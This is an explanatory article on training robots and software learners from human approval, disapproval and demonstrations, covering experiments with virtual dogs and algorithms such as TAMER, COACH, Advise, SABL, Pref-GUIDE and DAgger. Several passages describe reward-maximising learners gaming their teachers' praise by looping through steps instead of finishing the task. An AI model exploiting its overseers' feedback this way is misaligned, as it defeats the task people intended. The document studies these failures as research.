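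In all three versions, people could teach every type of learner to stay on the path or the wooden floor, but they were more successful at teaching the full task to the action-signalling learners. The reward-maximising learners tended to collect praise on the path without going into the house. The problem was the human teachers' feedback rather than the difficulty of the task, since a simulated teacher could train all six algorithms in Experiment 3a's setting by rewarding only arrival at the house and punishing stepping into the garden or walking backwards. In Experiment 3a, learners with a built-in model of how moves lead from tile to tile were harder to train than learners without one, because they were better at finding the loops.

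The teachers did not adapt to this. If they had noticed a dog exploiting their praise, they should have given less of it for the intermediate steps. In Experiment 3a, they gave reward-maximising and action-signalling dogs about the same amount, and among the reward-maximising dogs, they gave slightly more to those that exploited it better. In 3b, they gave reward-maximising dogs somewhat larger rewards for steps near the house. In 3c, the researchers detected no difference. The participants had at most 100 moves with each learner and no explanation of how it worked, so they might have behaved differently with more time.

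### From dogs to robots

Nobody in these experiments taught a robot. Ho and colleagues used dogs in the 2015 study because people are familiar with dogs, but not with robots, and are unlikely to think dogs capable of sophisticated thought. That makes the findings more surprising, because a dog seems a natural candidate for training with treats. People who know that a robot maximises reward might teach it differently, but according to the 2019 paper, even people who understand reinforcement learning commonly create positive reward cycles by mistake.

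The theorem applies to robots without modification, because it concerns the learner's objective, not its appearance. But the results with dogs don't show how often people create such loops when training a robot. A closer figure comes from *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014), in which participants trained a simulated robot to find its way through a 30-cell grid by pressing one key for +1 and another for −1. Of these trainers, 86.6% created such loops, which Knox and Stone call "positive circuits", compared with 92% of the dog trainers in Experiment 1a.

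The dog task is also much simpler than teaching a robot arm at a desk. It has nine tiles and a clear pause after each move, during which the participant must respond. An arm moves continuously, and its owner sometimes looks away. The analysis by Ho and colleagues also assumes that the learner's only reward comes from the teacher. Many robots have a built-in penalty for using time or energy, and a penalty of 0.13 per step was enough to remove the loop on the three-cell track.

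*Teaching is a Process* (2026) groups the teaching signals that people say they would use with a robot, and describes the person who gives evaluative feedback as a judge who validates or invalidates behaviour. One participant said they would give positive feedback when the robot turns towards the mess. This makes sense as encouragement, but a reward-maximising robot could get the feedback repeatedly by turning away from the mess and back again. Participants were describing how they would teach, and they may act differently with a robot in front of them.

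### Approval depends on what came before

So far, approval has meant "that action was right" and disapproval has meant "that action was wrong". But people also praise actions that are merely better than usual. A parent may applaud a toddler who gets half the soup into her mouth and frown at a ten-year-old who does the same.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with another virtual dog. Their participants, also recruited online, had to train it to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them by a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dog behaved as described for two runs.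 On the third, every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the feedback participants gave its first step, on a scale from −50 to +50.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

Trainers mildly approved of the same step if the dog had behaved badly before, and disapproved otherwise. Tiredness cannot explain this difference, because all three groups were responding at the same point in the session. It could explain why earlier studies found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on.

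MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles the advantage, a measure of how much better or worse an action is than following the learner's current policy. This would explain why teachers praise a good action less as it becomes habitual, and why they may praise a mediocre action at first but criticize it later. It also allows teachers to give stronger feedback for larger improvements. The group based its learning algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, on this assumption.

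The study's results only partly fit the proposal. Suppose that the bad, alright and good routes are worth 0, 5 and 8, and that the first step commits the dog to the alright route, a detour. The advantage of that step is then +5 for a dog that used to be bad, 0 for one that was already alright and −3 for one that used to be good. Under the proposal, people should have been neutral towards the alright dog and harshest towards the one that used to be good. Instead, the alright dog received the lowest average feedback, although the difference between those two dogs was not significant. Participants may have been disappointed that the alright dog was not improving, which the advantage does not measure. The study does establish that feedback after bad behaviour differed from feedback in the other two conditions.

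Experiment 2b points to a similar compromise. If feedback followed the advantage, people would stop praising a mastered step, yet they still praised it after a week of perfect behaviour. Their feedback moved in the direction the advantage predicts, but far more slowly. In Experiment 2a, people's ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with the true values, so they could at least track its progress.

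In *How people talk when teaching a robot*, Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues (2008) had people talk freely to a robotic dinosaur as it chose toy buildings to knock down. People changed what they said, and how they said it, according to the robot's earlier performance. The researchers conclude that a reward function that stays the same throughout training describes human feedback poorly.

This is also a problem for the action-signalling learner. If the owner praises the arm for clipping the corner of the laptop because last time it crossed the whole keyboard, the learner will count the praise as evidence that clipping the corner is what the owner wants. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) calls such models "policy-independent", because they assume that the teacher's feedback on an action does not depend on the learner's current policy. These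 models can still be useful, and one of them is Deep TAMER, the game-playing learner that outperformed its own trainers.

### Where feedback as reward has worked

The evidence against treating approval as reward comes mostly from tasks that end at a goal. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that the approach had some success in training the controller of a prosthetic arm and in teaching a software agent how to behave in an online chat room. But Ho and colleagues cite the chat-room project in *Social is special* as an example of machines that unlearn what people have taught them, and MacGlashan and colleagues mention that it had trouble when feedback tailed off.

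Both projects avoided the conditions in which positive reward cycles do the most harm. Knox and Stone class them as continuing tasks, which have no final state that a learner could benefit from avoiding. Both also discounted future reward heavily. The chat-room agent used a discount factor of 0.7, so a reward ten steps away counted for less than 3% of its full value. The prosthetic arm used a factor of 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13%. Knox and Stone found that earlier work on human reward also tended to use lower discount factors than is usual in reinforcement learning.

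They then showed that a learner can look far ahead and still do what its trainer wants. When their grid task ended at the goal, performance was best with low discount factors and collapsed as the factor approached 1. In the other version, the robot went straight from the goal back to the start, and rewards after the restart counted towards its return. Performance in that version was generally good at every discount factor below 1 that they tried, including 0.99.

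The three-cell track shows why the restart helps. Suppose moving from B to Goal still earns +1 but puts the learner back at A, with the rewards still counting. A learner that keeps finishing now earns +1 on every step, which is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Going back and forth between A and B is still worth about 2.1. The teacher has changed nothing, but finishing no longer ends the praise.

Looking ahead also has advantages over myopic learning. Knox and Stone found evidence that, with a high discount factor, trainers could convey where the goal was as well as which steps led to it. A robot that knows the goal can find another way when somebody blocks the usual route, whereas a myopic robot needs its trainer to approve or disapprove of each new step.

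The success depended on how thoroughly the learner could plan. On this small grid, the algorithm recalculated the value of every cell about 40 times between moves. When Knox and Stone used a version that updated nearby cells more often than distant ones, as many practical algorithms do, the trainers' preference for positive feedback caused problems again, even with the restart. A robot arm has far too many combinations of joint angles for full recalculation, so adding a restart to the mug task may not be enough to keep the arm from circling the laptop to collect positive feedback.

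## Learning algorithms for approval and disapproval

Existing algorithms treat a teacher's press of a plus or minus button as extra reward, as a score to predict, as an advantage, or as evidence about which action is right. Each interpretation suits some teachers and goes wrong with others.

Suppose the mug arm can pass the laptop in three ways. Crossing the keyboard has an action value of 0, clipping the laptop's corner has a value of 4 and going round has a value of 10. Suppose also that the owner's feedback equals the advantage. V is then about 0 while the arm nearly always crosses and about 10 once it nearly always goes round, so the same route earns different feedback at different times:

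| Route | Action value | Feedback while the arm crosses by habit | Feedback once it goes round by habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the keyboard | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Clip the corner | 4 | +4 | −6 |
| Go round | 10 | +10 | 0 |

The example follows a three-action case in MacGlashan and colleagues' paper.

### Adding feedback to the reward

The simplest design keeps an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and changes only the reward. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, write it as

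R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + B(s, a) × H(s, a)

R is the task's own reward. H is the stored feedback, +r for approval and −r for disapproval. B is a weight that grows when the person gives feedback and decays otherwise. The method assumes that approval is worth collecting in the same way as task reward, with one press equivalent to r points.

Nobody knows how much reward each signal of approval or disapproval should be worth. Griffith and colleagues tried values from 1 to 1,000 on two small video games and settled on 100 for Pac-Man and 1 for Frogger. In Frogger, any value above 1 could trap the learner in an endless loop when the feedback was sparse or inconsistent. In Pac-Man, the character stepped back and forth between two neighbouring cells until a ghost chased it away. Adding reward doesn't change which policy is best if every state has a fixed number, called its potential, and the bonus for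 each move is the discounted difference between the potentials of the two states. Such bonuses cancel out over a loop, but rewards based on people's approval and disapproval don't follow this rule.

A large task reward can stop a learner from looping, depending on the discount factor. For example, we can add a task reward of 10 for reaching Goal on the three-cell track from the section on what people mean. With a discount factor of 0.9, finishing from B is worth 11 and going back and forth forever is worth only 2.1, so the learner finishes. With a discount factor of 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 24.6, so the learner never finishes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone attribute such loops to people's bias towards positive feedback.

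Lowering the discount factor also shrinks the task reward. At 0.7, a reward of 10 on the twentieth step is worth about 0.01 at the start, too little to guide an arm towards the rack. Restarting the task at the goal avoids this problem, at least on a small grid.

This design fails on the three routes even without a loop. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and every route earns the same task reward, so only the feedback separates them. One +4 moves the estimate for clipping the corner to 2, and one +10 moves the estimate for going round to 5. The arm now goes round every time, and the owner is satisfied and stops giving feedback. Each run without feedback counts as a reward of zero and halves the estimate for going round. After two such runs that estimate is 1.25, which is below 2, so the arm goes back to clipping the corner.

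### TAMER: predicting the teacher's feedback

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, proposed a different design called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A reward for reaching the rack arrives at the end, and the algorithm has to work out which earlier moves led to it. But a person who sees the mug heading for the keyboard can already judge where the move will lead. Knox and Stone therefore treat a press as a label on recent behaviour, which turns the problem into supervised learning.

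The learner builds a model Ĥ(s, a) of the feedback it expects for each action in each state, and takes the action with the highest prediction. When feedback h arrives, it corrects the model. For a model that adds up weighted features of the situation, the update is

error = h − Ĥ(s, a)

w ← w + α × error × f(s, a)

Here f(s, a) is the list of features, w the weights and α the learning rate. TAMER doesn't use the task's reward and never adds up future feedback, so it is a myopic learner and gains nothing by circling the laptop. Knox, Taylor and Stone, in *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, compare human feedback to a noisy action value, since the feedback already reflects an action's consequences.

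The predictions only need to rank the actions correctly. TAMER also doesn't need random exploration in many tasks. If the trainer keeps punishing a bad action, its prediction eventually drops below that of some other action, and the learner tries that one instead. Knox and Stone acknowledge that this fails if the trainer doesn't know about a good action. It can also fail if the trainer is generous. If all predictions start at zero and the owner gives a mild +1 for clipping the corner, the arm never tries going round, because that action's prediction is still zero. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback* (2025) looks at this positive bias in TAMER-style teaching and how a robot's appearance relates to it.

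Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the learner improved, so they wanted a model that could keep adjusting. In the three-route example, if the arm tried every route equally often in both phases, a regression that averages its labels would learn −5 for crossing, −1 for clipping the corner and +5 for going round. The −1 matches neither the +4 nor the −6 the owner gave for clipping the corner, but the ranking of the routes is correct.

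Real training is less balanced, because a learner repeats whichever action it currently rates highest. Suppose the arm has received one +4 for clipping the corner and one +10 for going round. It now goes round every time, and the owner's praise fades to +1 instead of stopping. After three +1s, the average for going round is 3.25, below the 4 for clipping the corner, so the arm clips the corner. The owner's −6 then lowers that action's average to −1 and the arm goes round again, but the owner has had to teach the same lesson twice.

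TAMER makes no update when feedback is zero, so complete silence from the trainer does no harm. It ignores silence because the trainer may have looked away, or may have stopped giving feedback after deciding that the policy is good enough.

In 2009, Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two tasks, including one in which a simulated car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Ordinary users could train TAMER, and it reached a good policy in fewer attempts than algorithms that learned without a human trainer. Early versions depended on features chosen by a designer. In 2018, Deep TAMER replaced those features with a deep neural network, which allowed people to train a learner on raw game images in short sessions.

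### Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans

MacGlashan and colleagues built their algorithm, COACH below, for teachers whose feedback changes with the learner's habits. (This is the COACH that learns from approval, not the one that learns from corrections.) It adapts a standard type of reinforcement learning called actor-critic. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates V and, after each step, works out how much better or worse things went than expected:

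δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

On average, δ equals the advantage of the action just taken, provided the critic's estimates are right. If people's feedback is already an advantage, the algorithm needs no critic, and the feedback f can take the place of δ:

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ stands for the policy's parameters, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change them to make the action more likely. Positive feedback moves them that way and negative feedback moves them the opposite way. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the fact that the learner takes, and so updates, some actions more often than others. MacGlashan and colleagues show that the policy converges to a local optimum, meaning one that no small change would improve, if the feedback equals the advantage on average. A teacher would need to see inside the learner to know its policy exactly, so in practice they estimate it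 by watching.

In the version of COACH used on a real robot, each action has a preference score that feedback changes directly. With a learning rate of 0.1, one +4 adds 0.4 to the corner's score and one +10 adds 1.0 to the score for going round. When praise for going round fades to +1, each press still adds 0.1, and no feedback leaves the score unchanged. A later −6 for the corner subtracts 0.6 from its score, for a net change of −0.2. COACH adds feedback up instead of averaging it, so the labels that caused problems for the regression don't cause problems here.

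It works less well with teachers who give another kind of feedback. If the owner presses plus only when the mug reaches the rack, the earlier choice of route receives no feedback of its own. If the owner keeps praising the arm for clipping the corner out of politeness, twenty presses of +1 add 2.0 to that route's score, twice what one +10 added for going round, and the arm may hardly ever try the better route again. People in the virtual-dog experiments kept praising steps that the dog had long mastered.

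MacGlashan and colleagues compared update rules under simulated feedback in an 8 by 5 grid, with a reward of +5 at the goal and −1 on each of the six cells directly between the start and the goal. According to Zhang and colleagues, whether each algorithm converged depended critically on whether it received the kind of feedback it was designed for.

### Feedback that arrives late

People usually take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, according to MacGlashan and colleagues, and a robot may have made dozens of small decisions by then. Knox and Stone found that a trainer can label one particular action when steps are several seconds apart, but that several steps per second is too fast.

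TAMER divides each piece of feedback among recent steps, according to how likely each one is to have prompted it. The simplest method gives an equal share to every step between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds before the press. If a robot decides every 33 milliseconds, that window contains about 18 steps, so each gets roughly 5.5% of the feedback.

Suppose the mug moves at 50 centimetres a second and the owner presses "minus" half a second after it reaches the laptop's edge. The window then runs from 0.3 seconds before the mug reaches the edge to 0.3 seconds after, so half the blame falls on movements over the bare desk. Over many presses with varying delays, the steps above the keyboard should receive more blame than the steps around them, but the algorithm cannot distinguish them from a single press.

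COACH shifts the feedback back by a fixed number of steps, d, and then uses an eligibility trace, a fading record of what the learner did:

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a), for the state and action d steps ago

θ ← θ + α × f × e

The decay rate λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far back the feedback reaches. With a shift of 0.2 seconds, steps of 33 milliseconds and λ at 0.95, an action taken 0.8 seconds before the press gets about 40% of the weight of one taken 0.2 seconds before it, and an action taken two seconds before gets about 6%.

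Neither method helps with feedback that comes early. People sometimes use the button to encourage the learner, or to comment on what they think it is about to do. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) mentions two remedies from earlier work: an algorithm that can assign feedback to intended future actions, and a separate button for encouragement, which made people's use of the evaluation button more in line with the algorithm's assumptions.

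Slowing the learner down is simpler where the task allows it. Cederborg and colleagues had their Pac-Man pause briefly after every move so that people could judge the move. A robot arm could pause at each turning point on the way to the rack, but pausing would change a task such as pouring or catching.

### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot used coarse colour features of the camera image to choose whether to drive forward or backward, turn left or right, or do nothing. The trainer, one of the paper's co-authors, gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 with a Nintendo Wii controller and could not see the features. The objects used were a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top.

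The trainer taught three behaviours directly: following the ball, hiding from it, and approaching it when it was far away but backing off when it was near. Two more behaviours built on earlier lessons. In one, the robot went back and forth between the ball and the cylinder when both were present, because the trainer had separately taught it to approach each object and then turn away. For the other, the trainer used the ball as a lure, a technique from animal training. The robot first learned to follow the ball, then followed it to the cylinder, where the trainer gave a single +4. Afterwards it drove to the cylinder without the ball.

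COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes including the time to check that it worked. TAMER learned the three direct ones and failed at the two that built on earlier lessons.

Part of this difference comes from how far back feedback applied. For the +4 button, the trainer's version of COACH set λ to 0.9999, so an action from two minutes earlier still received about 70% of the full weight. One press could therefore reinforce the whole drive to the cylinder. TAMER's window was 0.8 seconds, and MacGlashan and colleagues expected it to fail with the lure.

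TAMER's other failure concerns the meaning of feedback. It tended to forget earlier lessons while learning new ones, so the trainer had to repeat them. To show why, MacGlashan and colleagues set up a case where the robot should stay put whenever the ball was present and drive forward if it saw only the cylinder. They taught it to stay with many rapid presses, which TAMER adds together into a large score, and then taught it to drive forward. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed. The trainer rewarded this with one press, but the score was so much lower than before that the robot switched to driving forward.

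For example, suppose the model predicts 8 for staying and 5 for driving forward. One press gives staying a label of 1, which is 7 lower than predicted. If the update corrects half the error, the prediction for staying drops to 4.5, below the prediction for driving forward. COACH would have made staying more likely, as it does with any action that receives positive feedback.

The study shows that COACH can work on a physical robot with fast decisions and noisy input. It is weak evidence that COACH is better for ordinary users, because the only trainer knew the algorithm's assumptions and deliberately taught to suit them, varying the size of the feedback and reducing praise over time. The results are also qualitative, and MacGlashan and colleagues designed the unlearning case to expose TAMER's weakness.

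The robot also had only five actions to try. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* describes this kind of learning as better suited to simulation than to the real world, because the learner has to explore so much by itself. A hand with many joints would be a much harder test than the TurtleBot.

### Approval as evidence about the right action

Griffith and colleagues discard the size of the feedback and keep only whether it said "right" or "wrong". Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that a label is correct with a fixed probability C, the teacher's consistency. For each action in each state it counts the approvals minus the disapprovals, Δ. The probability that the action is right is then

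P(right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If C is 0.8 and the owner has approved of going round two more times than they have disapproved of it, the formula gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. One extra approval would give 0.80, and equal numbers of approvals and disapprovals would give 0.50. With a less reliable teacher, whose C is 0.55, two extra approvals give only 0.60.

The learner can also learn from the task's reward. Advise multiplies the action probabilities learned from reward by those learned from feedback, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the arm's own experience gives a probability of 0.7 for crossing the keyboard and 0.3 for going round, while the owner's feedback gives 0.06 and 0.94. The products are 0.042 for crossing and 0.282 for going round, so the arm goes round with a probability of 0.87. Because the feedback never becomes reward, nobody has to decide how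 much reward praise is worth, and the learner can't increase its reward by circling to collect praise.

In tests with a simulated teacher who labelled every action correctly, Advise beat the method that adds feedback to reward. On a scale where 0 is a learner without feedback and 1 is the maximum possible reward, it scored 0.77 against 0.54 in Pac-Man and 0.45 against 0.11 in Frogger. When the teacher responded only half the time and was right 80% of the time, Advise still scored higher in Frogger (0.22 against 0.05) but scored lower in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.17). In a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 states, Advise still helped, while methods that had needed hand-tuning for the small version made almost no difference.

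Advise needs an estimate of C. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 wasted most of the feedback. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can produce a bad policy, especially when feedback is rare. With C at 1, a single mistaken "wrong" rules out an action until an approval cancels it. Griffith and colleagues left delayed feedback for later work.

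Cederborg and colleagues then tested the method with 26 volunteers, who labelled moves in recorded games of Pac-Man. They set C at 0.7. The learner practised on two boards, and its average score over 1,000 games measured the quality of the labels:

| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| Human teachers | 462 | 413 |

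The researchers were surprised that people did better than the simulated teacher. The simulated teacher used only one winning strategy as its standard and marked every departure from it as wrong, whereas people could approve of several good strategies. The volunteers judged fixed recordings, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when the teacher's standards change along with the learner.

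"Policy shaping" has two unrelated meanings. Griffith and colleagues use it for algorithms that treat feedback as information about the policy. MacGlashan and colleagues use it for a way of teaching in which the trainer praises a flawed action while it is an improvement and punishes it once it no longer is. The owner's +4 and −6 for the clipped corner are policy shaping in the second sense, which the Policy Shaping algorithm does not support.

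Suppose that while the arm is still learning, the owner approves twice of the corner and twice of going round. Advise records a Δ of 2 for both, because it ignores the difference between +4 and +10. Two later disapprovals bring the corner back to zero, while going round stays at 2. The arm ends up with the right answer, but it takes one disapproval to cancel each early approval.

### What silence means

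Advise and TAMER learn nothing from an action that gets no response. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, argue that this discards information. Many dog trainers give a treat for a correct action and withhold it otherwise, so the dog learns from a missing treat that it made a mistake.

Loftin and colleagues sorted 227 online training sessions by when people gave explicit feedback. In 125, people usually rewarded right actions but did not respond to wrong ones. In 93 they usually responded to both, in 6 they mostly just punished wrong actions, and in 3 they seldom responded at all.

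Their model describes a teacher with three numbers. The first, ε, is the probability of misjudging an action. The other two, μ⁺ and μ⁻, are the probabilities of staying silent after an action that the teacher thinks is right or wrong. They give

P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

With ε at 0.1, the same silence can support opposite conclusions:

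| Teacher | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Silence after a right action | Silence after a wrong action | What silence suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Nothing |
| Mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.82 | Wrong, by 4.6 to 1 |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | Right, by 4.6 to 1 |

Loftin and colleagues built two algorithms on this model. SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning) takes the three numbers as given and uses Bayes' rule to find the action the teacher most probably wants. I-SABL also infers the teacher's habits, which it can do by checking how often the teacher stayed silent in situations where explicit feedback has already settled the right action.

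In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues tested both with people who trained a cartoon dog to chase rats from a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 places, and the dog had to run towards it. In the first study, 71 people finished training at least one dog. The dog learned the whole task in 53% of sessions with SABL, compared with 17% for a TAMER-like method that ignored silence and 19% for one that counted silence as zero reward.

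SABL assumed a teacher who responds to both right and wrong actions, so it learned nothing from silence. Its advantage in that result must come from another part of its model, such as treating feedback as a "right" or "wrong" that may be mistaken instead of as a number.

The second study, which 26 people completed, is the better test of whether learning from a trainer's silence helps. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. Loftin and colleagues think SABL was slower than before because these participants, who came from dog-training forums, were more likely to reward right actions and ignore wrong ones. The task suited the model well, since each rat required one separate decision and the trainer had two seconds to judge it.

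An owner who stops praising a mastered action could mislead this kind of learner. Suppose the arm has inferred that its owner mostly gives rewards rather than punishments. Each approval for going round multiplies the odds in favour of that route by 9, so two approvals multiply them by 81. The owner then stops giving approval because the arm has learned the route. Each silent run cuts the odds to 22% of their previous value, and after three they are slightly below even. I-SABL could revise its estimate of the owner's habits, but its model cannot represent habits that depend on how well the arm is doing.

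The designs therefore suit different kinds of silence:

| Design | Effect of silence | Teacher it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback added to reward | Counts as zero, so earlier praise fades | Responds every time |
| TAMER | None | Sometimes looks away |
| COACH | None | Stops praising what the learner has mastered |
| Advise | None | Sometimes looks away |
| SABL and I-SABL | Counts for or against the action | Has steady habits and pays attention |

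Telling people how a learner will interpret their silence does not necessarily improve their feedback. Cederborg and colleagues' volunteers were silent 30% of the time. After a first round with open instructions, the researchers told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence as approval and the other half that it would take silence as criticism. Telling volunteers that silence meant approval lowered the quality of their labels from 462 to 447 on one board and from 413 to 371 on the other, while telling them it meant criticism made little difference.

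The learner did best when it treated silence as approval, even for people who had heard that silence meant criticism. People may naturally use silence to show approval. But most moves in the recordings were better than random, so calling every move good also worked better than calling every move bad. Treating silence as approval could do harm on a robot that mostly makes mistakes.

### Feedback that drifts

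*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes the field's central theoretical contribution as the recognition that human feedback is not the task's reward. Even so, researchers have returned to adding feedback to reward. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) describe GUIDE, a 2024 system in which a person continuously rates the learner between −1 and +1. GUIDE adds the rating to a sparse reward at the end of the task and trains a regression model to supply ratings after the person has left. Ji and Chen credit it with superior performance on visually demanding games. The reward at the end may partly explain this, since it gives the learner an incentive to finish.

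Its weakness is the regression. Ji and Chen examined ratings from 50 people, who each spent 5 minutes on a bowling game and 10 on each of two games of searching and hiding. Similar behaviour often received very different ratings, though less so in bowling. Ji and Chen suspect that people reward exploration early on and punish it later, once they expect the learner to head for the goal. Inattention would produce the same scatter, so the ratings alone don't prove that people's standards changed.

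Their remedy is to compare ratings given close together. Pref-GUIDE takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds, and turns them into 45 pairs. In each pair, the behaviour with the higher rating counts as preferred, unless the two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, in which case the pair counts as a tie. The system then fits a reward model r to the pairs, using

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

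The three routes show why this can help. While the arm crosses by habit, going round earns +10 and the corner +4, a difference of 6. Once the arm goes round by habit, they earn 0 and −6, again a difference of 6. The owner's standard has moved by 10 points for both routes, so the shift cancels out in the difference. This cancellation is exact only for actions in the same state, and a robot passes through many states in five seconds, so some of the drift remains.

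Pref-GUIDE beat the regression when a person's feedback was good. A second version, which combines the models from all 50 people by voting, did well whatever the quality of any one person's feedback. In the harder games it outperformed a detailed reward function written by experts. But Ji and Chen tested Pref-GUIDE only in games, and a robot with one owner has no other people's models to combine.

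Turning ratings into comparisons also brings back an old problem, because adding 1 to every reward changes none of the comparisons. They therefore can't determine whether an ordinary step should earn slightly more or less than zero. In a task with an end, the added constant can determine whether a learner that adds up future reward finishes or keeps going in circles. An engineer who used this method on the mug arm would have to set the constant separately, for instance by subtracting a small amount from the reward at every step.

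## Learning from demonstrations: copying actions or inferring goals

When the owner leads the arm round the laptop by hand, the arm gets a recording of movements that worked rather than a score to interpret. An algorithm can use this recording in two main ways. Behavioural cloning copies the movements, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make them the best choice and then uses that reward to plan movements.

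### Copying the teacher's actions

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict what the teacher did at each recorded moment. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the usual loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

L(θ) = −E[log π(a | h, g)]

Here a is the teacher's action, h is what the robot has recently observed, g is the task, θ is the policy's parameters and E is the average over the whole recording. If the policy gives the teacher's action a probability of 0.9, the loss for that moment is about 0.1, and if the probability is 0.1, the loss is 2.3. The loss is the same whether the policy gave the remaining probability to an equally good movement or a disastrous one, because only the teacher's action appears in the formula.

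The method assumes that the teacher's actions are worth copying and that the robot's input contains whatever the teacher was reacting to. It also needs a policy that can represent more than one acceptable action in the same situation. Suppose the owner passes 20 centimetres to the left of the laptop's centre in half the demonstrations and 20 centimetres to the right in the other half. A network that outputs a single movement and minimises the squared error will learn the average, which goes straight over the keyboard. A policy that outputs a distribution over movements can represent both routes.

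The most troublesome assumption is that the robot will face the same situations as the teacher. In supervised learning, training and test examples normally come from the same source, but a robot's own actions determine what it sees next.

### How small errors compound

Once a cloned arm drifts towards the laptop, into positions that the demonstrations did not cover, its errors can compound. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps, ε the policy's error rate in the states the teacher visits, and J the expected total cost of a run in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

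J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

With an error rate of ε = 0.001 and a run of T = 100 steps, a learner whose errors did not compound would make Tε = 0.1 mistakes per run on average. The bound allows an extra cost of up to 100² × 0.001 = 10. For a run of 200 steps, the two figures are 0.2 and 40.

Some tasks reach the bound. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could come from a 10% chance of a mistake on the first step and no mistakes afterwards. If that mistake ruins the whole run, the expected number of steps lost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the risk is 0.001 on every step and the arm never recovers from a mistake, the expected number is about 4.9. An arm that can get back on course will lose fewer steps than in either case.

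This analysis counts each action as right or wrong, but a real arm's movements are always slightly off. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even if the teacher's and learner's policies are both simple. For example, a deviation of 1 millimetre that grows by 5% per step reaches 13 centimetres after 100 steps. Plain cloning avoids this problem if the teacher's demonstrations are varied enough, which is a reason for the owner to vary them instead of repeating one neat path.

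Many robot policies choose a long block of movements at once. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains that people often justify this by saying it leaves fewer decisions at which errors can build up. A run of 500 steps in blocks of 100 requires only five decisions. But the arm doesn't use new camera images during a block, which lasts more than three seconds at 30 steps a second.

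### DAgger: labels for the learner's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) addressed the cause directly in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* with an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). DAgger starts by cloning a set of demonstrations. The learner then runs the cloned policy, and the teacher labels each state it visits with the action the teacher would have taken there. The algorithm adds these labelled states to the original data, trains a new policy on all of it and repeats the process. When the mug drifts towards the laptop, the owner labels that state "back to the left", which gives the next policy an example of how to recover.

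The new bound is

J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the lowest error rate that a single policy could achieve on the states from all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher acts from then on. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the middle term is 0.1 if u is 1. It is 0.5 if u is 5, as when each mistake takes five steps to correct and each step adds 1 to the cost. If a mistake can ruin the whole run, as when the robot spills coffee into a keyboard, no later correction can undo the damage, so u is 100 and the term is back to 10. The error rate may also be higher than it was for the demonstrations alone, because the policy must fit more varied situations.

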